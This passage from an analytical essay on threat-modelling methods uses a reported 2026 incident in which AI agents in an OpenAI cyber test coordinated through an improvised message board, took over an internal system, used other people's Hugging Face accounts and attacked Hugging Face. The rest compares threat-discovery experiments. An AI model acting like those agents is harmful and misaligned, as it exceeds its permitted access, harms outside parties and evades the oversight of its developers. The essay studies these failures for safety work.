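| Everything in OpenAI's records on 6 July 2026 | Agents in the same test had coordinated and taken over an internal system; agents in another experiment had used other people's Hugging Face accounts | Recombination |
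| The reports published on 26 August 2026 | The whole attack | Restatement |

The second baseline is hypothetical, because OpenAI had the records but had not turned them into a list. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents using an improvised message board during ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI paused its cyber tests and repaired the system. The leaders handling that incident didn't know about the message board or why it mattered, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

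Like the student theses in the shoebox, the information existed but was hard to find. Participants in a gap-finding workshop in early July could have made a valuable discovery just by reading the company's own incident records, but only if they had known that these records belonged together.

### Tests and safeguards before the attack

None of the three policies is known to have led to a test or safeguard for the whole combination. When OpenAI introduced its research categories, it said it was still "working to develop threat models and advanced capability evaluations" for them. In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the thresholds for misalignment were "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

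OpenAI had safeguards against parts of the pathway. It had designed the test environment to prevent unauthorised network activity, so it had considered that an agent might try to get out. It also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in the tests in this incident.

OpenAI had a demanding test for cybersecurity, and the harm came from that test. A capability test needs a capable model with few restrictions, and this test also gave the agents a reason to look for ways to attack. Threat modellers should therefore include their own tests in the system diagram.

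The safeguards OpenAI introduced afterwards cover much more of the combination. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of their reasoning in all training and testing that involves tool use. It has built a test of how often models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and it is training models to stop when a task is impossible. These changes show that the pathway was relevant to decisions, but not that OpenAI will foresee the next one. The company warns that "future incidents may not resemble this one".

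### What OpenAI and others said about foresight

OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on whether it should have responded sooner. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter post says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, saying the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. METR doesn't settle the question because its agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well the safeguards and the company's own investigation worked.

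OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation to better recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so it may have tested the current system on an incident that helped shape it.

Some earlier outside criticism of the Preparedness Framework now looks prescient. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" was a doomed approach, especially for autonomy. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, expressed concern that models would undermine safeguards and that "this might be hard to notice".

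The LessWrong post comes closer to describing late detection than the framework's categories do. But neither passage describes a test that leads to an attack on another company, and both would fit many incidents that never happened. They can be credited with identifying a weakness in the framework, but not with predicting this pathway.

### The kind of actor and the age of the list

The aim of the espionage campaign, stealing secrets, was easy to understand, so a forecaster could start with states and their likely targets and then ask how AI would help. The agents under test instead targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold information about their test. A forecaster who asked who would want to attack Hugging Face would probably have listed thieves and spies, not AI agents under test.

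To find this pathway, a threat modeller would have to start from the task instead of the victim. Applying the guideword "no" to "the task has a solution" raises the question of what a persistent agent would do if the task had none. That question seems obvious now, perhaps because of hindsight bias, and it doesn't identify Hugging Face as the victim. But it could have led to a useful test in which agents receive impossible tasks and the testers record whether they stop, ask for help or look for a workaround.

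The two incidents also show that baseline lists can become outdated at different speeds. The 2018 forecast missed the commercial coding agent partly because such products were years away. OpenAI's framework was 15 months old when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but some of the most useful evidence was much newer than the framework. The first known message from one agent to others appeared on 12 May, 60 days before the attack began.

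*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* gives an idea of how often developers update such documents. It lists versions from May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, seven to nine months apart. A pathway that develops in 60 days can easily begin and end between two versions. A developer could revise its internal list more often, for example after every security alert involving an agent. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had a reason to update its list on 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

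## Controlled comparisons of threat-discovery methods and why AI has so few

An incident can show that a threat model had a gap, but not whether another method would have found the gap in time. Testing that requires a controlled comparison, in which researchers ideally assign teams to methods at random and score all results by the same rule. The clinic workshops fell short of this because they differed in people and time as well as method. Software security researchers have come closer, usually with students as participants.

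### Two versions of STRIDE

STRIDE was already popular when Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen tested it with 57 students in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. They wrote that no earlier empirical study had measured its cost and effectiveness. They did not test any other method for comparison. Tuma and Scandariato (2018) then compared two versions of STRIDE in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*.

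In the per-element version, analysts examine each component of a system by itself. In the per-interaction version, they examine pairs of components that communicate. For a home monitoring system, a per-element team might ask how an attacker could impersonate the central gateway, while a per-interaction team might ask what could go wrong when a sensor sends data to it.

The 2018 experiment had 110 students in teams of about three to five. Mbaka and Tuma repeated it with 45 students in 22 teams, nearly all of them pairs (*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, 2022). They randomly assigned 12 teams to the per-element version of STRIDE and 10 to the per-interaction version. They marked each reported threat as correct or incorrect against a ground truth adapted from the earlier experiment.

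| Average per team | 2018: per element | 2018: per interaction | 2022: per element | 2022: per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Incorrect threats | 14.2 | 15 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 62% | 58% | 40% | 43% |

The per-element teams did slightly better in 2018 and slightly worse in 2022. Neither experiment found a significant difference in precision or in correct threats per hour. Much of the per-interaction lead in 2022 came from one team, which reported 10 correct threats and 30 incorrect ones in 55 minutes. Without that team, the per-interaction teams' average falls from 3.57 correct threats per hour to 2.77.

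Because the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two versions are equally good, Mbaka and Tuma also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any difference big enough to matter. They set the threshold at half a correct threat per hour and five percentage points of precision, and the data couldn't rule out differences that large on either measure. They concluded that the versions were not equivalent, but failing an equivalence test only means that the data can't settle the question. The margin of error on precision was about 20 points in either direction, so the test would have failed even if the two averages had been identical. An experiment would need about 500 teams per version to have an 80% chance of confirming equivalence within five points.

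Recall matters most for a gap-finding method, and the replication didn't measure it. Mbaka and Tuma say recall differed significantly between the two versions in the 2018 study, but Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, say it did not. Tuma co-wrote all three papers.

### Specialists and students

Tuma and colleagues ran their own comparison with specialists from the car industry. A team of three used STRIDE, and a team of four used eSTRIDE, in which analysts first identify the most important assets and then look only for threats to those. Both teams analysed a phone app that updates vehicle software.

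The STRIDE team reported 27 threats, but 15 lacked enough detail to judge. The other 12 were correct. The eSTRIDE team reported 13 threats, and all were correct. Six threats appeared on both lists. The eSTRIDE team found eight high-priority threats, including all four that the STRIDE team found.

Only one team used each method, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the team. Tuma and colleagues name team dynamics as the most important confounding factor. The eSTRIDE team had an extra member, a trainee, and may have tried harder because its method was new. The STRIDE team's expert on the system arrived half an hour late for the last session. Several of the researchers had helped to create eSTRIDE. *Finding security threats that matter*, a longer version of the study by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, covers two industrial cases. It again reports the same number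 of threats overall but twice as many high-priority ones with eSTRIDE. The second case makes the finding more credible, but two cases are too few to rule out luck.

Larger experiments can mislead too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Two Risk-Based Security Methods* (2013), Labunets, Paci and colleagues divided 28 master's students into groups and had them solve four tasks using CORAS, which represents risks in diagrams, and SREP, which describes them in text. CORAS was more effective than SREP for identifying threats. In *An experiment on comparing textual vs visual industrial methods* (2014), 29 students used CORAS and another textual method, SecRAM. The students preferred CORAS, but it was no more effective than SecRAM.

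Mbaka and Tuma describe a later paper, *On the Equivalence Between Graphical and Tabular Representations for Security Risk Assessment* (Labunets, Massacci and Paci, 2017), as a replication of the 2013 experiment. The 2017 paper found the visual and textual methods statistically equivalent in the quality of the threats and safeguards that participants identified. The results may differ partly because it, like the 2014 experiment, compared CORAS with a different textual method from the one used in 2013. But a company that adopted CORAS because of the 2013 result would have had little reason by 2017 to expect the same advantage.

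### Applications with known flaws

Student experiments need a ground truth, which researchers usually write themselves. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) instead used software built with deliberate flaws for people to practise finding. One application, VulnBank, imitates a bank and has 63 known flaws, including 10 in its AI customer support. The researchers compared Microsoft's STRIDE-based Threat Modeling Tool with their own tool, which used GPT-5.

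| Tool and input | Known flaws covered | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 | 56% |
| GPT-5 tool, diagram only | 46 of 63 | 73% |
| GPT-5 tool, with some project documentation | 54 of 63 | 86% |
| GPT-5 tool, with more documentation | 52 of 63 | 83% |
| The two documented results merged | 58 of 63 | 92% |

On a second application with seven known flaws, the GPT-5 tool covered all seven and Microsoft's covered four.

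The lead of 58 to 35 overstates the GPT-5 tool's advantage, because its result combined two sets of runs and used extra documentation. The result for the diagram alone, 46 to 35, is a fairer comparison, but Adamov and colleagues still ran their own tool three times and Microsoft's only once. They didn't penalise false positives, so a tool could score higher by producing more output. An expert decided which threats matched which flaws, and the paper doesn't say whether the expert knew which tool had produced them.

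Because the total is known, these results can also test the capture-recapture formula used on the clinic workshops. The two documented results covered 54 and 52 flaws, with 58 different flaws between them, so they had 48 in common. The formula gives a total of 54 × 52 ÷ 48 = 58.5, which implies that the tool missed almost nothing, when it had actually missed five flaws. Both results came from the same model, which probably tended to overlook the same flaws.

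Planted flaws measure recall of known threats, not the ability to discover new ones. Somebody had to think of each flaw before putting it into VulnBank, and a practice application contains flaws that testers are expected to recognise, so a tool that recited a standard list could score well. Finding a 64th flaw that nobody had planted wouldn't change its score. GPT-5's training data may also have included the applications, and the model might recognise their structure even though Adamov and colleagues renamed them. The test is best for screening out methods that miss too many familiar problems, but it could wrongly exclude a method designed to find only unfamiliar ones.

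### What AI has

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) pursued the same aim for generative AI in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. They tested three methods on one real product, a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They scored the methods against a list of ten risks for language-model applications published by OWASP, a software security organisation. Nine of the ten applied to the system.

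The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of the nine. The other two methods, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI, covered the same three plus prompt injection. None of the methods covered supply-chain vulnerabilities or excessive agency (giving an AI system more freedom to act than is safe).

This is useful for choosing between the three methods, but it isn't a controlled comparison of discovery. The same researchers applied all the methods, so what they learned from one could have helped with the next. Scoring against the OWASP categories, like scoring against VulnBank's 63 flaws, gives no credit for a threat that nobody has listed. Seven of the company's developers rated the methods without trying them, after reading a report on the results. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", although it is the first item on OWASP's list.

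No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned teams to different methods of finding AI harm pathways. One may still exist, especially unpublished inside a company. The AP2 study compared two methods but used a research team for one and an automated tool for the other. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, planned a randomised experiment involving AI and tried it out on 41 students. But their participants use a language model to judge which listed threats to ordinary software are real, rather than to search for new ones.

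### Documented obstacles

Controlled comparisons are uncommon even in ordinary security. Labunets (2016), in *Security Risk Assessment Methods*, points out that people have proposed many methods over several decades, but few evaluations show whether they work.

The lack of a ground truth is a well-documented reason why controlled comparisons are rare. Mbaka and Tuma note in their 2024 plan that threat analysis doesn't guarantee completeness. Adamov and colleagues used vulnerable applications because reference lists written by experts can have gaps too. The problem is worse for AI harm pathways because many depend on what people, such as determined fraudsters, do outside the software, and nobody can plant that behavior in a test application.

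Experts are also scarce. In their replication, Mbaka and Tuma cite an estimate that the United States was short about 314,000 security professionals in January 2019. Of the 15 studies they reviewed, mostly replications in software engineering, 73% used only academic participants. Presumably even fewer people understand both AI agents and a field such as invoice fraud.

Working in teams makes the shortage worse. Members of a team influence one another and produce a single list, so each team counts as one result, whatever its size. The 45 students in the 2022 replication supplied 22 results, and the seven car-industry specialists supplied two.

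Somebody then has to decide which findings match. As with the clinic lists and the AP2 threats, this is slow, and judges can disagree. Tuma and Scandariato needed a separate ground truth for every diagram their students drew. In *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, Tuma and Mbaka (2022) planned to give everyone the same diagram in later experiments. This makes findings much easier to compare, but participants are unlikely to find threats that the diagram leaves out.

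These obstacles kept the security experiments small, but they only partly explain why AI has so few controlled comparisons. Security researchers faced the same obstacles and still ran experiments, using students as participants.

### Likely reasons specific to AI

Nobody has surveyed AI developers about why they don't run such experiments, so the remaining explanations are inferences.

Some findings are too dangerous to share. The organizers of a workshop on biological weapons can't give its best ideas to a few dozen student teams, or publish them so that others can check the scoring. This is a good reason not to run an open experiment on those pathways, but it doesn't justify having no open experiments at all, because researchers could test the same methods on an invoicing agent and publish everything.

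AI systems also change faster than researchers can study them. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched for methods in June 2025 and published their comparison in 2026. A developer might reasonably doubt that last year's results apply to this year's product, but a comparison of methods doesn't need the latest model as long as both groups work on the same version. If guideword workshops outperform open discussion on a two-year-old agent, that is still some evidence about guidewords.

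The lack of any requirement to test these methods may matter more. The 2025 review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades developers' written policies on criteria that include open-ended red-teaming. A developer can presumably improve its grade by committing to an exercise, without showing that the exercise finds more than the same people would find unaided. Developers also have little incentive to check. If a comparison showed that an expensive method worked no better than an open discussion, the company would have to explain why it had relied on that method.

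### How many teams an experiment needs

The number of teams depends on how large a difference the experiment should be able to detect. Let *d* be the difference between the two methods' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much teams using the same method vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is

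teams per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

With *d* = 0.8, which researchers conventionally call a large difference, the formula gives 24.5. A correction for small samples raises this to 26.

In the 2022 replication, the standard deviation was about 3.5 correct threats per team. The table uses that figure to show what various differences would mean in practice.

| Difference (*d*) | Difference in correct threats | Teams per method | People in total, working in pairs | People in total, in teams of five |
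|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 26 | 104 | 260 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 64 | 256 | 640 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 176 | 704 | 1,760 |

Teams in the replication found between five and six correct threats on average, so even the experiment in the top row could reliably detect an improvement only if a method raised that average by about half. The replication, with 22 teams, would have missed a difference that large more than half the time.

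An AI developer could afford the top row, since hiring 260 specialists for one day at $1,000 each would cost $260,000. Finding 260 suitable specialists would be much harder than paying them.

Counting only new pathways requires more teams, because new pathways are rare. Suppose that teams using one method add an average of two pathways to the baseline list and teams using another add three. If the results varied only by chance, an experiment would need about 40 teams per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some teams would surely be better than others, which would increase the number needed.

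### Affordable designs

A crossover design can reduce the number of teams needed. Each team uses both methods, but on different products, and half the teams start with each method. The researchers also vary which product goes with which method, in case one product is easier. Comparing each team with itself removes much of the variation in ability. If a team's scores on the two products have a correlation of 0.5, about 15 teams are enough to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 52 in the ordinary design. If the scores are uncorrelated, the crossover needs about 27.

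Teams in a crossover trial can't unlearn the first method before they try the second. A team that has spent the morning asking what would happen if each step didn't occur will probably keep asking in the afternoon, when it is supposed to be having an open discussion. This makes the methods look more alike than they are. The researchers can check for this by analysing only the morning sessions, but they then lose the advantage of comparing each team with itself.

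Researchers could measure recall over missing pathways by hiding some entries from a list of known ones. For example, they could remove 12 of 60 known pathways, give teams the other 48 as a baseline, and score each team by the share of the 12 it recovers. Unlike the VulnBank test, this gives no credit for repeating what the list already contains. But specialists may remember the missing entries, and pathways that somebody has already found are probably easier to find than those everyone has missed.

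Unpublished incidents would make better hidden gaps. One of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May 2026, three months before the company published its report on the Hugging Face attack. In the meantime, OpenAI could have described its test environment to outside teams and recorded whether any suggested that the agents might coordinate. But each incident can be used only until it becomes public, and few companies would show outsiders the system involved while still investigating.

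A control group with no method would show whether the method helps at all. Its members get the same product, documents, time and reporting form as the method group, but decide for themselves how to work. They should study the product while the method group learns the method, so that both groups have equal preparation. Mbaka and Tuma's 2024 plan includes such a group, which judges threats without a diagram or a language model. In Tuma and Mbaka's 2022 plan, the groups work in separate classrooms so that ideas don't spread between them.

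Participants will still know which group they are in, so those given the new method may try harder and the others may lose interest. An "unstructured" group of experienced threat modellers may also use a good deal of structure out of habit. A method that does no better than this group may still be useful to beginners.

The same judges should rate all the candidates without knowing which method produced them, using a rating protocol like the one for the invoicing company. With 15 teams, two sessions each and 20 candidates per session, the judges would have 600 candidates to rate. At five minutes each, that would take each judge 50 hours, though merging duplicates first would shorten it. Judges may still recognise a guideword workshop from phrases such as "no confirmation" or "too many payments". If they tend to reject unfamiliar pathways, blind judging won't help the method that produces more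 of them.

Language models are the cheapest participants. A team could run a model 200 times with a set of guidewords and 200 times with a plain request for harm pathways, using the same description of an invoicing agent and the same length limit. That is enough to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations without recruiting anyone, and the runs are easy to assign at random. The result would apply to that model and those prompts, but it might not hold for people or for other products, since all 400 runs would test a single product. Running the model 20 times on each of 20 products would give much better evidence about the method, but someone would have to prepare 20 product descriptions and 20 baseline lists.
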